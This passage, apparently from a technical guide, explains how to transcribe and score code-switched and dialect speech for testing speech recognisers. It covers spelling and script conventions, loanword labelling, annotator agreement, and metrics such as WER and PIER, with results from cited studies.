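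New, unpublished recordings are the safest, provided they stay private. Testing a commercial recogniser means sending it the audio, so the tester should first check whether the company keeps customers' recordings or trains on them, and choose a setting or contract that prevents both.

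## Transcribing the recordings and marking the languages

A scorer counts every difference from the reference transcript as the recogniser's mistake, so transcribers partly decide what counts as an error. Two careful people can transcribe the same recording quite differently. In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (2026), Bhogale, Javed and colleagues asked experienced transcribers to correct a recogniser's output in 22 languages, then compared the result with existing human transcripts of the same audio. The two human versions differed by an average word error rate (WER) of 20.4%. Some differences came from mistakes or unclear audio, and others were valid spellings of the same word.

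In these invented examples from the Houston hospital's calls, the recogniser has heard every word correctly:

| Rule nobody fixed | Reference | Output | Errors counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fillers | eh necesito una cita | necesito una cita | 1 |
| False starts | mi ci-- mi cita | mi cita | 2 |
| Numbers | a las dos y media | a las 2:30 | 3 |
| Names | la doctora Kathy | la doctora Cathy | 1 |
| Loanwords | el escáner | el scanner | 1 |
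| Spoken forms | pa'l lunes | para el lunes | 2 |

That makes ten errors in twenty reference words, a WER of 50%. Normalisation can remove some of these differences before scoring, but it works much better if all the transcribers followed the same rules.

### Fillers, false starts, numbers and names

A transcriber can write down everything the speaker says, including fillers, repetitions and abandoned words, or leave these out. In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026), the two kinds of transcript for the same audio differed by 3.7% WER on TED-LIUM, a set of talks, and by 12.1% on AMI, a set of meetings. Changing only the reference transcript raised Whisper's WER on TED-LIUM from 5.7% to 7.3%, although Whisper missed 3.8% of the content words with either reference.

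Deleting every "uh" and "um" with a program only partly solves this. *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (2024) reports that a series of such rules worked less well than using two reference transcripts, one verbatim and one cleaned. For example, the rules missed repetitions of three or more words.

It is safer to write everything down and mark whatever a scorer may later want to remove. A program can delete a marked filler but cannot restore one that nobody transcribed. The team behind *ZAEBUC-Spoken*, the corpus of Arabic and English meetings, published a rule set that other testers could adapt:

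- Keep repetitions, and mark cut-off words with two hyphens, as in *arch--*.
- Choose interjections from a fixed list and put a percentage sign in front of them.
- Write numbers as words.
- If the speaker mispronounces a word, write the intended word between equals signs.
- Put unclear words in double parentheses.

The corpus has 4,792 interjections, 1,339 partial words and about 72,600 complete words. If the reference transcripts kept all the interjections and partial words, a system that left them out and made no other mistakes would have a WER of nearly 8%.

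Writing numbers as words is especially useful for mixed speech, because digits don't show which language the speaker used. A speaker could have said "2:30" as *dos y media* or *two thirty*.

Names need an agreed source of spellings, such as the hospital's staff list. For privacy, the *ZAEBUC-Spoken* team covered participants' names with beeps in the audio and put labels such as "Student1" in the transcript. A scorer has to skip those labels, because a recogniser can't produce them from a beep.

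### Dialect words and unsettled spelling

Transcribers of dialect have to decide whether to keep the speaker's grammar. If someone says "they almost alike" and the transcriber writes "they are almost alike", systems that correct the speaker will score better. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) found that human transcripts of African American English differed from one another by about 10% to 20% WER, partly because of grammar. A recogniser's score could rise or fall by 5% depending on the reference. A reference for testing recognition should contain the words the speaker said.

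Spelling is harder to settle. Paudel (2026), in *Synthetic-to-Real Code-Switched ASR*, released 15 hours of Nepali podcasts in which speakers mix in English. In one clip a speaker says that the point is not to spend less. The reference transcript twice has the colloquial हैन ("is not") where the recogniser wrote the standard होइन. The reference also has "must do" as two words where the recogniser wrote one, and the two transcripts use different nasal signs in "you". These differences count as five errors in eleven words, a WER of 45%, although both transcripts mean the same thing.

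There are several ways to handle a dialect that has no agreed spelling:

- **Spell by sound.** This keeps the dialect visible, but people hear and write sounds differently. In *TuGeBiC* (2022), a corpus of Turkish–German conversations, transcribers only sometimes wrote colloquial forms such as *gidiyom* ("I am going") for the standard *gidiyorum*.
- **Use the standard language.** This is easier to keep consistent, but the test can no longer distinguish a system that transcribes dialect from one that replaces it.
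- **Follow a written convention.** The *ZAEBUC-Spoken* team used CODA, a set of spelling rules for Arabic dialects. The Gulf word for "very" sounds like *waayid*, but its Standard Arabic relative has a *j*, and CODA generally follows the relative. It makes exceptions for some distinctive dialect endings.
- **Accept several spellings.** Bhogale and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest alternatives for each word in its sentence, and 61 native speakers corrected the lists.

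The native speakers took 1.2 minutes per utterance to check a list of permitted spellings, half as long as transcribing the utterance. The references in *Vimarsha* (2026), a newer benchmark of Indian languages, also include such lists. In Bhogale and colleagues' test, accepting alternative spellings reduced the average gap between Gemini and a better recogniser from 18.1 to 11.5 points, so more than a third of the apparent gap came from spelling. An over-generous list could count real errors as correct, which is a good reason to have native speakers approve each list.

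### The script of an embedded word

When two languages use different scripts, the simplest rule is to write each word in its own language's script. Paudel did this for English and Nepali, which uses the Devanagari script.

Without a rule about which script to use, the same word appears in both. In *Multilingual and code-switching ASR challenges for low resource Indian languages*, Diwan, Vaideeswaran and colleagues (2021) found this in the Hindi–English and Bengali–English lectures they released for a competition. They edited the final test by hand so that English words appeared only in Latin letters, then compared ordinary WER with a version that accepted either script. Accepting either script lowered the average WER by 1.2 to 2.3 points, depending on the system.

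That is a small share of error rates around 30%. *SN-WER* (2026) proposes scoring Indian languages with all the text converted to one script, but recommends reporting the result beside ordinary WER because captions in the wrong script are worse for readers.

Words that combine two languages need their own rule. Paudel separates a Nepali ending from an English word, so "on the phone" becomes *phone* in Latin letters followed by मा as a separate word. The *ZAEBUC-Spoken* team joined the two parts with a plus sign. Diwan and colleagues wrote mixed Bengali–English words entirely in Bengali script. Any of these can work, but if the reference has two words and the recogniser outputs them as one, a correctly recognised word counts as two errors.

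### Loanword or switch?

A rule that assigns each language a script doesn't settle how to write a word that may belong to both. *ArzEn-ST* (2022) reports that transcribers of the Egyptian Arabic interviews in the ArzEn collection generally wrote Arabic in Arabic letters and English in Latin letters. But they wrote *mobile*, *film* and *camera* in both scripts, since Egyptians use these words in ordinary Arabic. In one of Paudel's reference transcripts, *context* and *chicken* are in Latin letters and *burger* is in Devanagari.

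Whether a word is marked as a borrowing or a switch affects its spelling, the number of switches, and which words count towards the point-of-interest error rate (PIER). In *Borrowing or Codeswitching?*, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2022) labelled borrowings separately from switches in 9,500 mostly Spanish tweets. They found a switch into another language in 2,495 tweets and a recent borrowing in 2,017, with 403 containing both. Counting borrowings as switches would have raised the share of tweets with a switch from 26% to 43%.

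Researchers have tried several tests for telling the two apart.

**Would a monolingual person know the word?** The first annotators of these tweets followed a "monolingual grandparent" rule, under which a word was not a switch if a grandparent who spoke only Spanish would recognise it as Spanish. The rule is easy to remember, but the annotators applied it inconsistently. Álvarez Mellado and Lignos also suspect that imagining an older relative led annotators to label recent borrowings as switches, so they suggest imagining a "monolingual cousin" instead.

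Álvarez Mellado and Lignos counted a word as borrowed if it appeared in the Royal Spanish Academy's dictionary, in a dictionary of American Spanish, or as the title of a Spanish Wikipedia article. Two people who look up the same word should get the same answer, but the answer depends on the dictionary. Álvarez Mellado and Lignos added the dictionary of American Spanish because guidelines written for Spain missed words such as *party* and *nice*, which are established borrowings in parts of Latin America.

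**Does it follow the grammar of the main language?** In *mensajes offline* ("offline messages"), the English adjective follows the noun, as a Spanish one would, so they labelled it a borrowing. This test works for some phrases but cannot determine whether a single noun is a borrowing.

The *ZAEBUC-Spoken* team wrote an English word in Arabic script if Arabic speakers commonly use it and the speaker gave it an Arabic pronunciation. Only people with the recording can apply this test. Pronunciation alone would be a poor guide, because speakers also use the sounds of their main language for words that are clearly switches, as the Swahili-speaking builder did with *plaster work*. Requiring the word to be common partly solves this problem.

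None of these tests fully separates loanwords from switched words, a boundary Álvarez Mellado and Lignos call "fuzzy". For testing recognisers, a separate loanword label is probably the most practical answer, because it lets a scorer accept both spellings and calculate the error rate on switched words with and without loanwords. Transcribers should also keep a shared list of decisions, so that *lunch* gets the same label in every call. A program can then flag any word with two labels, as Álvarez Mellado and Lignos did with *server* and *tweet*.

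### HiKE's loanword labels and three levels of switching

Paik and colleagues labelled every loanword in HiKE, the Korean–English test set they released in 2025 and published in March 2026, and accepted each one in either Korean or Latin letters. They say this reduced measurement noise by an average of 5.1% in the mixed error rate, which counts Korean characters and English words, and 5.9% in PIER.

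HiKE has 1,121 utterances, about 2.2 hours of speech from 13 bilingual speakers. The researchers wrote 575 scripts on eight topics, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a similar one for each, and corrected the results. The speakers read the scripts aloud in quiet places on their own devices.

Each utterance also has a label for the kind of switching:

- **Word level** (457 utterances): a single English word replaces a Korean one.
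- **Phrase level** (607): the speaker inserts a longer English phrase, which can change the word order.
- **Sentence level** (57): the language changes only between sentences.

These labels show differences that an average hides. Whisper large and gpt-4o-transcribe had similar mixed error rates overall, 25.8% and 23.3%. But Whisper had 30.6% on word-level switches and 12.3% on sentence-level ones, while gpt-4o-transcribe had 17.8% and 27.5%. Paik and colleagues suggest that gpt-4o-transcribe learned from text, where single inserted words are common. A company whose callers mostly insert single words would do better with gpt-4o-transcribe.

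The researchers then trained Whisper medium further on two kinds of data, a Korean collection of natural speech with word- and phrase-level switches and a set they made by joining Korean recordings to English ones. Each cell in the table gives the mixed error rate, followed by PIER.

| Training | Word | Phrase | Sentence | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% / 40.6% | 33.6% / 51.7% | 17.9% / 31.1% | 37.3% / 46.1% |
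| Natural mixed speech | 9.9% / 19.8% | 10.3% / 19.1% | 8.0% / 22.7% | 10.0% / 19.5% |
| Joined recordings | 21.0% / 33.0% | 27.6% / 32.9% | 7.5% / 16.0% | 23.9% / 32.1% |
| Both | 22.6% / 27.9% | 22.7% / 36.9% | 6.0% / 13.5% | 21.8% / 32.0% |

Natural mixed speech helped most. It more than halved the mixed error rate even on sentence-level switches, although it contained none. Joined recordings also helped at every level, which is useful where no natural mixed speech exists. Oddly, combining the two did much worse overall than natural speech alone. However, the natural data also raised Whisper's character error rate on Korean FLEURS from 3.4% to 6.0%.

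The sentence-level results are the least reliable, because 57 utterances are too few to distinguish 7.5% from 8.0%. Small differences at the other levels also call for caution, because there are only 13 speakers.

### Labelling the language of each word

A tester needs a language label on every word to count switches or calculate the Code-Mixing Index or PIER. The set of labels depends on the community. Ashungafac and colleagues used only "English" and "not English" for AfriSwitch, while Álvarez Mellado and Lignos used labels for Spanish, English, other languages, borrowings, names, and punctuation or symbols. Some words also need an "ambiguous" label. In a Spanish–English call, *no*, *doctor* and *hospital* have the same spelling in both languages, and the sentence often doesn't show which language the speaker meant.

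If each language has its own script and the transcribers followed the script rule, a program can label each word's language from its letters. But the labels then depend on how the transcribers wrote loanwords, so an English word written in Arabic script counts as Arabic.

When languages share a script, marking them in a transcript requires either software trained to tell them apart or human labelers. If software does the labeling, people should check a sample of its labels, as they did for AfriSwitch. The sample should include short words, which are easily confused, and words that mix languages, because checking only long English phrases would make the software look more accurate than it is.

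Marking closely related varieties may require human annotators throughout. Since many words belong to both Standard Arabic and dialect, the *ZAEBUC-Spoken* team labelled whole utterances instead of words. One annotator rated 1,158 of them on a five-step scale from pure Standard Arabic to pure dialect, and a second reviewed the ratings. A third annotator settled the 22.5% of utterances on which the first two disagreed.

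### Review and agreement between transcribers

Most careful teams, like AfriSwitch's, have at least two people look at each transcript. For *ZAEBUC-Spoken*, an Emirati transcribed everything. A Yemeni who had lived in the Emirates for a long time then revised the transcripts, followed by an Egyptian, so that speakers of different dialects heard each recording.

Starting from a machine's draft saves time, but its mistakes can remain in the final transcript. Paudel had Gemini models write the first version, and two bilingual annotators then checked every clip against the audio. They found 161 cases where the draft had translated Nepali speech into English and 819 where it had duplicated words. If these errors had remained, a system that transcribed the speech correctly would have been marked wrong for each one.

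Drafts also influence spelling. In Bhogale and colleagues' experiment, the transcribers kept the recogniser's valid spellings, so the corrected transcripts were closer to the recogniser's output than to the original human transcripts. A tester comparing several systems should therefore not use one of them to write the drafts.

To measure agreement, two people independently transcribe the same sample, and a program calculates the WER between the two versions, treating one as the reference. *Benchmarking Evaluation Metrics for Code-Switching Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) reports that four annotators who worked on the same 203 sentences differed from one another by an average of 17.4% WER and 8.2% character error rate (CER), which it attributes to the lack of standard spelling. If a recogniser differs from the reference by about as much as a second person would, most of its "errors" may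 be differences in convention.

Paudel reports 98.4% character-level agreement between the annotators on 500 clips. Word-level agreement would be about 92% if words average five characters and each disagreement falls in a different word. The annotators also started from the same drafts, which makes agreement more likely.

For language labels, plain agreement is misleading because most words belong to the matrix language. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

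**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose two people each label 100 of 1,000 words as English, and 70 of those words are the same. They give the same label to 940 words, or 94%. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.67. This is much lower than the raw agreement of 94%, and they agree on only 70 of the 130 words that either of them called English.

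The next step is to read the disagreements, add a rule for each common kind, and try again on new clips. *Creating a Large Multi-Layered Representational Repository of Linguistic Code Switched Arabic Data* (2019) describes guidelines developed this way, over several rounds and thousands of words labelled by four native speakers. A tester should refine the rules on a small pilot, because adding a rule after half the recordings are finished means going back over that half.

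### Taiwanese Southern Min

Lau and colleagues, who audited FLEURS, also describe a case in which volunteers collected recordings of Taiwanese Southern Min (Taiwanese Hokkien) without agreeing on a script. The language was historically unwritten. People now write it in Chinese characters, one of several Latin spelling systems, or a mixture. Taiwan's education ministry recommended a set of characters between 2007 and 2009, but speakers had still not settled on a standard by early 2025.

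The volunteers who built the Taiwanese set for Common Voice, Mozilla's crowdsourced collection, told the auditors that most speakers cannot read or write the language well. Of those who can, some are comfortable only with characters and others only with Latin letters. The volunteers wrote each prompt in both scripts so that either group could take part.

Speakers then apparently read each prompt once, so the text contains everything twice and the audio only once. For the hypothetical prompt 食飯 *tsia̍h-pn̄g* ("to eat a meal"), a recogniser that correctly writes 食飯 is still scored as missing the second half of the reference.

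The set has other faults besides its very short entries. Only 48.3% of the 21 hours of audio is speech. Many sentences that volunteers had approved for future recording are in Mandarin.

Writing both scripts was a sensible way to include more speakers, but it produced an unusable reference. A tester could avoid this problem by recording conversation, because then only the transcribers need to read and write the language. If the community uses both scripts, transcribers can write two references, and the tester can score each system against the one that matches its script.

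Lau and colleagues propose a checklist for new datasets, especially in languages without strong written standards:

1. **Study the language situation.** Find out who speaks the language, how many can read it, which scripts they use and how they feel about them.
2. **Decide what the dataset is for.** Choose a formal or everyday variety and a script, together with linguists, community members and native speakers.
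3. **Write detailed instructions.** Tell contributors which spelling, script and variety to use, especially where few people have learned to write the language.
4. **Check text and audio.** Use software to reject silent clips and wrong scripts, and people to reject the wrong dialect or register.
5. **Publish the decisions.** Release them with the data, so that users know what the transcripts represent.

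The fifth step is easy to skip. AfriSwitch's linguists wrote spelling rules for each of the 12 languages in its published results, and native speakers checked the rules. The public release doesn't include them, so anyone who scores a new system on the recordings has to guess what they are.

### Who should make the decisions?

Native speakers of the variety in the recordings should decide how to spell words, ideally with a linguist who can turn their choices into rules. The people who will use the transcripts should decide what to include. At the hospital, bilingual staff could decide whether callers say *escáner* or *scanner*, and doctors could say whether they need false starts transcribed.

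Transcribers who don't know a dialect can easily replace it with the standard language without noticing. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* suggests that Rev, a transcription company, clarify how its style guide treats African American English. People who know the variety may consider some of its grammatical features essential even if they seem dispensable to an outsider. If the reference transcripts are "corrected" to the standard language, the test gives its best scores to systems that make the same replacement, and speakers of the dialect can't tell this from the published scores.

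Hiring a company to transcribe the recordings can introduce a second bias if it also sells a recogniser. In the same study, Rev's human transcripts and its recogniser's transcripts were the most similar to each other. *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, which also used Rev's transcribers, acknowledges that this probably favoured Rev's system slightly.

Being a native speaker does not settle every transcription question, however. Common Voice's contributors merged the two written standards of Norwegian, which Lau and colleagues cite as an example of communities deciding without enough expertise or consensus. In Norwegian, "Have I covered myself with song and playing the harp" is *Har jeg dekket meg med sang og harpespill* in Bokmål and *Har eg dekt meg med song og harpespel* in Nynorsk. Four of the eight words differ, so a perfect transcript in one standard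 has a WER of 50% against the other.

Choosing one standard can also make a minority's way of writing look like an error, and speakers may come to see the dataset's spelling as the official one. Lau and colleagues see an opportunity in this, because building a dataset makes a community discuss unsettled questions of spelling and dialect. They want communities to lead that work deliberately, but acknowledge that their checklist assumes access to linguists and native speakers, which small teams may not have.

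## Scoring mixed-language and dialect transcripts

Two transcripts can have the same word error rate (WER) even when one loses every embedded word and the other keeps them all. In this invented call to the Houston hospital, two of the ten words are English: *Quiero cancelar mi appointment porque no tengo ride para mañana* ("I want to cancel my appointment because I don't have a ride for tomorrow").

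| System | Output | WER | Error rate on the English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | quiero cancelar mi porque no tengo para mañana | 2/10 = 20% | 2/2 = 100% |
| B | quiere cancelar mi appointment porque no tengo ride pa mañana | 2/10 = 20% | 0/2 = 0% |

A clerk who reads A's transcript cannot tell what the caller wants to cancel. B's transcript has two trivial slips.

The same effect occurs in real speech. Ugan, Pham and Waibel (2024), in *DECM*, ran Whisper on 3.4 hours of German YouTube videos in which about 8% of the words were English or derived from English. They ran it once with automatic language detection and once with the language set to German.

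| Whisper setting | All words | German words | English-derived words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 16.6% | 15.0% | 34.7% |
| Set to German | 17.7% | 15.0% | 49.5% |

The overall WERs differ by 1.1 points, which a buyer might reasonably ignore, but the gap on English-derived words is almost 15 points.

### Point-of-interest error rate

Ugan and colleagues proposed the point-of-interest error rate (PIER) in 2025 to measure this directly. A program lines up the output and the reference as it would for WER, then keeps only the errors that fall on chosen words:

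**PIER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions at the chosen words) / number of chosen words**

For mixed speech, the chosen words are normally those from the embedded language. If the languages use different scripts, the program can identify these words by script; otherwise, someone has to label them. Extra words at the end of an output count as errors only if the last word of the reference is a chosen word. Because insertions count, PIER can exceed 100%, as WER can.

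A tester can also compute PIER on a narrower group of words. On the German videos, Whisper large-v3 had a PIER of 30.4% on wholly English words and 45.2% on words that combine German and English, such as *gecancelt* ("cancelled").

PIER does not measure how important a word is. Suppose system C returns *quiero cancelar mi appointment porque tengo ride mañana*. It dropped *no* and *para*, so its WER is also 20%. Its PIER is 0%, although the caller now seems to be cancelling because they have a ride.

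### Lower WER, worse English

To test whether WER can mislead developers, Ugan and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on speech without language switches. The training data combined single-language utterances from the training sets of three mixed-language collections with an equal amount of English from other sources. They then tested the model on mixed-language speech from the same collections, with automatic language detection.

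| Test set | Overall error rate, before → after | PIER, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher, Spanish–English | 29.4% → 27.9% | 36.4% → 50.8% |
| SEAME, Mandarin–English, 3.9 hours | 53.8% → 52.9% | 64.5% → 68.5% |
| SEAME, Mandarin–English, 7.5 hours | 31.0% → 36.1% | 58.7% → 72.5% |
| ArzEn, Egyptian Arabic–English | 52.8% → 39.7% | 59.0% → 57.2% |

The overall figures are WERs, except for SEAME, where the researchers used the mixed error rate. On Fisher, WER fell by 1.5 points, but the error rate on the English words rose by 14 points. A developer who looked only at WER would have kept the new version. The extra recordings probably helped with Spanish because they resembled the test recordings, but they probably also taught the model to stay in one language.

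However, WER and PIER both improved on ArzEn, and both got worse on the longer SEAME set, where WER alone would have revealed the decline. The two measures also cover different speech, because Ugan and colleagues excluded single-language utterances from PIER but not from WER. Some of the improvement in WER may therefore come from utterances that contain no language switch.

PIER can be just as misleading on its own. When the researchers set the original Whisper to English on ArzEn, the model got more of the English right but made the Arabic useless. Its PIER improved from 59.0% to 38.8%, while its WER rose from 52.8% to 103.8%.

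Reading WER and PIER together avoids both mistakes. *Adapting Language Balance in Code-Switching Speech* (Ugan, Pham and Waibel, 2025) trained Whisper on ArzEn with a loss that penalized errors on English words more than errors on Arabic words. With a weight of 1.5, PIER fell from 19.6% under ordinary training to 18.3%, while WER hardly changed (31.4% to 31.2%). With a weight of 2, both rates got worse, and the model struggled with utterances entirely in Arabic.

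### Error rates at the switch points

PIER groups words by language. Okocha and Grant instead group them by their distance from a switch, to find out whether errors cluster there. They use two measures:

- **Switch-entry token error rate (SETER):** the share of switch points that the system got wrong.
- **Switch-point error rate (SPER@k):** the share of words that the system got wrong among all words within *k* places of a switch point. SPER@0 is the same as SETER.

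Parakeet transcribed "mo love airports, but mo hate flying" as "Molov Airport Bomo eight flying". The switch points are *love*, the second *mo* and *hate*. Parakeet missed all three, so its SETER is 100%. The SPER@1 window includes one word on either side of each switch point, which here covers all seven words, so SPER@1 is the same as the WER, 6/7 or 86%.

In short utterances with many switches, a windowed rate soon becomes an ordinary error rate over the whole sentence. SETER is the more informative of the two.

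Unlike PIER, both measures ignore insertions, so they don't penalize a system that adds a paragraph of invented text. Testers should therefore always report them alongside WER.

### Eleven systems on English–Yoruba speech

Okocha and Grant applied these measures in September 2026 to the 2,000 English–Yoruba utterances mentioned earlier. They come from AfriCodeSwitch, a collection of short recordings by 100 speakers on 13 subjects. The eleven entries cover ten models because Whisper appears twice. "ALM" marks the audio language models.

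| System | WER | SETER | SPER@1 | SPER@3 | English words wrong | Yoruba words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v2 | 66.1% | 68.9% | 67.2% | 65.2% | 34.4% | 99.0% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B (ALM) | 66.2% | 66.8% | 65.0% | 63.2% | 32.9% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 67.6% | 70.4% | 68.2% | 66.0% | 37.9% | 99.2% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 70.0% | 68.7% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 33.5% | 99.4% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 (ALM) | 70.1% | 73.1% | 69.7% | 67.3% | 40.2% | 98.4% |
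| Whisper large-v3, set to English | 71.2% | 70.2% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 36.8% | 98.9% |
| Granite-Speech-4.1-2B | 73.5% | 72.9% | 69.6% | 67.2% | 38.9% | 99.4% |
| Whisper large-v3, automatic | 74.8% | 73.0% | 71.3% | 69.2% | 46.0% | 96.6% |
| Audio Flamingo 2 (ALM) | 119.8% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B (ALM) | 137.1% | 77.2% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 57.7% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (ALM) | 202.9% | 78.0% | 75.2% | 72.8% | 57.3% | 91.3% |

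Parakeet and Kimi-Audio differ by 0.13 points on WER. Okocha and Grant tested this difference by repeatedly drawing random samples of the utterances, and found that it could easily be chance. Kimi-Audio was 2.1 points better on SETER, with an error range of 0.8 to 3.3 points. Canary-Qwen's WER is clearly worse than Parakeet's, but the two do equally well at the switches.

The advantage at the switch points is real but small, since both leading systems still miss about two-thirds of them. It may also be less certain than the margin of error suggests, because the researchers resampled utterances rather than speakers, which usually makes margins too narrow.

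The models transcribed hardly any of the Yoruba words correctly. Qwen2.5-Omni had the lowest error rate on them, 91.3%, but it also produced a lot of extra text, which this measure does not count.

The direction of the switch affects the error rate more than the choice of system does. The stronger systems missed 95% to 100% of the words that switch into Yoruba and 40% to 53% of those that switch into English, so SETER here mostly reflects how badly they recognise Yoruba. For example, if half of the switches go into Yoruba, a system that misses 98% of the switches into Yoruba and 45% of the switches into English will have a SETER of about 71%, close to the figures in the table.

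Comparing English words that follow Yoruba with all English words gives a better estimate of how much switching languages increases errors. The systems missed 40% to 53% of the English words that follow Yoruba and 33% to 46% of all English words. This suggests that switching adds about seven percentage points, far less than the gap in error rates between the two languages. The words after a switch may also be harder for other reasons.

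Okocha and Grant also ranked the systems by WER and by their error rate on Yoruba words, and found almost no correlation (−0.10). They conclude that WER is a poor guide to how well a system handles mixed speech. This conclusion is sound, but the correlation is weak evidence for it because nearly all the Yoruba error rates are between 96% and 100%, which leaves little variation to compare with WER.

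#### Which systems claim to support Yoruba?

Whisper's 96.6% is a failure on a language its developers say it supports, while Parakeet's 99.0% was to be expected because it is an English-only model. Okocha and Grant do not state which of the other systems are advertised as supporting Yoruba.

Current recognisers can transcribe Yoruba, though with many errors. On the Yoruba–English recordings in AfriSwitch, Ashungafac and colleagues measured a WER of 45.5% for Intron's Sahara 2.5 and between 70.3% and 89.7% for the other four systems. These figures are only roughly comparable with Okocha and Grant's, because the recordings differ and Ashungafac and colleagues told every system which language was dominant.

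### Normalisation rules

Normalisation rules written for English can cause problems when a transcript includes a second language. The table shows some of the rules that Ashungafac and colleagues used for AfriSwitch, with invented examples of what can go wrong elsewhere.

| Rule | Difference it removes | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Delete fillers such as *eh* and *um* | One transcriber writes them and another does not | *Um* is also German for "at", as in *um drei Uhr* ("at three o'clock") |
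| Turn number words into digits | *twenty five* and *25* | A rule that knows only English numbers leaves Swahili *tisini* ("ninety") as a word |
| Turn dictated punctuation into symbols, then delete them | *full stop* and a full stop | The list includes *coma*, a spelling of "comma" in some languages, so a hospital would lose a medical word |
| Replace hyphens and apostrophes with spaces | *follow-up* and *follow up* | Spanish *pa'l* ("for the") becomes two words |

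If a rule deletes a word from both the reference and the system's transcript, that word can no longer cause an error, so an overbroad rule makes every system look better. A tester should print the list of deleted words and have a speaker of each language read it.

Ashungafac and colleagues also wrote separate rules for each of the 12 languages they tested. These cover accepted spelling variants, local spellings of English loanwords, and where one word ends and the next begins.

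Leaving out such rules can distort a comparison between systems. Abdoli and colleagues left out most of the usual Arabic rules because they wanted to compare the raw output of each service. One of their Egyptian speakers says "I feel like my account got hacked and I can't log in". Google's Chirp 3 made ten errors on the thirteen words, a WER of 76.9%. In three of the ten, it left out the *hamza*, a small sign above or below a letter that many Arabic writers also omit. A rule that ignores the sign would lower the WER to 7/13, or 53.8%. gpt-4o-transcribe wrote the signs, so its WER would have stayed at 38.5%.

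The overall WER also depends on how a tester averages the results. Ashungafac and colleagues divide the total number of errors by the total number of reference words, while Gupta and colleagues calculate a WER for each utterance and average those. If a system gets a two-word utterance completely wrong and an 18-word utterance completely right, the first method gives a WER of 2/20, or 10%, and the second gives 50%.

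### Comparing words across scripts

A word in the wrong script raises PIER more than WER. If a system recognises every English word in an Arabic sentence but writes them in Arabic letters, the Arabic words keep its WER moderate, but its PIER is 100%, the same as if it had left the English out.

One solution is to transliterate both texts into a single script before scoring. *Benchmarking Evaluation Metrics for Code-Switching Automatic Speech Recognition*, a 2022 study of Egyptian Arabic mixed with English, tested how well this and other scoring methods match human judgement. Four bilingual speakers listened to the recordings and corrected 3,903 outputs from three recognisers, changing as little as possible. They could accept English words in either script and did not see the original reference transcripts.

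On the sentences that all four corrected, their versions had an average WER of 43.8% against the original references. Ordinary scoring would have rated these transcripts as poor, even though a bilingual speaker had just made each one acceptable.

The researchers then compared each automatic score with how much correction the output had needed. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Score | Correlation with correction needed |
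|---|---|
| WER | 0.55 |
| BERTScore, a measure of similar meaning | 0.58 |
| Character error rate (CER) | 0.66 |
| Distance between the sounds of the two texts | 0.75 |
| CER after converting to Arabic script and unifying spelling variants | 0.80 |

The simplest repair, conversion, did best, and it also brought the scores closer to the share of characters that needed correcting. For the best recogniser, that share was 7.9%. Its ordinary CER was 47.0%, which fell to 15.3% after conversion. The comparison somewhat favours character-based scores, because the researchers also measured the corrections in characters.

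Transliteration does not always change WER much. In *Gujarati-English Code-Switching Speech Recognition using ensemble prediction of spoken language* (Sharma, 2021), it lowered WER only from 32.5% to 31.5%. It can also hide errors when words from the two languages sound alike. In the sentence about the hacked account, gpt-4o-transcribe wrote the *in* of *log in* as إن, which is also the Arabic word for "that" and appears earlier in the same sentence. After conversion to Arabic script, a scorer cannot distinguish the English word from the Arabic one.

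Bhogale and colleagues compiled lists of permitted spelling variants within each language, which lowered error rates on Indian languages by 6.3 points on average. If a language model generates the variants, some may be spellings that nobody uses, and a speech recognition system that produced them would be scored as correct. To prevent this, *Vimarsha* had 133 annotators check the lists in 22 languages, and a second person verified each final set.

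### Tone marks

Yoruba spelling uses accents to mark tone and dots below some letters. Without them, *igba* can mean "two hundred", "calabash", "time" or "garden egg", a kind of aubergine. Igbo *akwa* can similarly mean "cry", "bed", "cloth" or "egg".

Many testers strip diacritics from both the reference and the system's transcript before scoring. Ashungafac and colleagues keep them, because otherwise a system gets credit for a word even if it hasn't distinguished it from others that differ only in their diacritics. They note that this makes their WERs for languages such as Yoruba and Igbo look higher than published figures that ignore diacritics.

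There is also a case for stripping the tone marks before scoring. Okocha and Grant note that Yoruba text on the web often lacks them, and readers can usually work out the word from the sentence. The right choice depends on who will use the transcript. A podcast search engine can probably manage without tone marks, but a publisher of Yoruba schoolbooks needs them. Reporting error rates with and without the marks takes little extra work and shows how much of the error comes from them.

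In Okocha and Grant's test, that share was tiny. Stripping the marks changed WER by about half a point or less for most of the eight stronger systems, because they wrote so little correct Yoruba that the marks hardly mattered. Okocha and Grant name Kimi-Audio, which improved by 1.9 points, as the exception, but in their results Whisper with automatic detection improved by 3.1 points.

The WER of some systems rose, in one case from 137.1% to 146.3%. Removing marks from both texts cannot turn a correct word into an error, so the two calculations probably differed in some other way, such as how they divided the text into words. Changes of a fraction of a point are therefore not worth interpreting.

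### BERTScore and the size of the gap

BERTScore compares the meaning of two texts instead of their spelling. A language model turns each piece of a word into a list of numbers, and pieces with similar meanings get similar lists. The program matches every piece of the output with the most similar piece of the reference, and the other way round. It averages the similarities in each direction and combines the two averages into a score that is normally between 0 and 1. A multilingual model should give *feature* and its Persian spelling similar lists, so writing the word in Persian letters lowers the score only slightly.

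Abdoli and colleagues argue that testers should use BERTScore as the main measure of how far apart systems are on Arabic and Persian. They found that it ranked the four systems in the same order as WER on all three of those language pairs. But WER, they say, exaggerates the gaps about threefold because it counts harmless spellings as errors. Their evidence is the Egyptian Arabic result:

| | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | Google Chirp 3 | Difference |
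|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 13.1% | 59.7% | 46.6 points |
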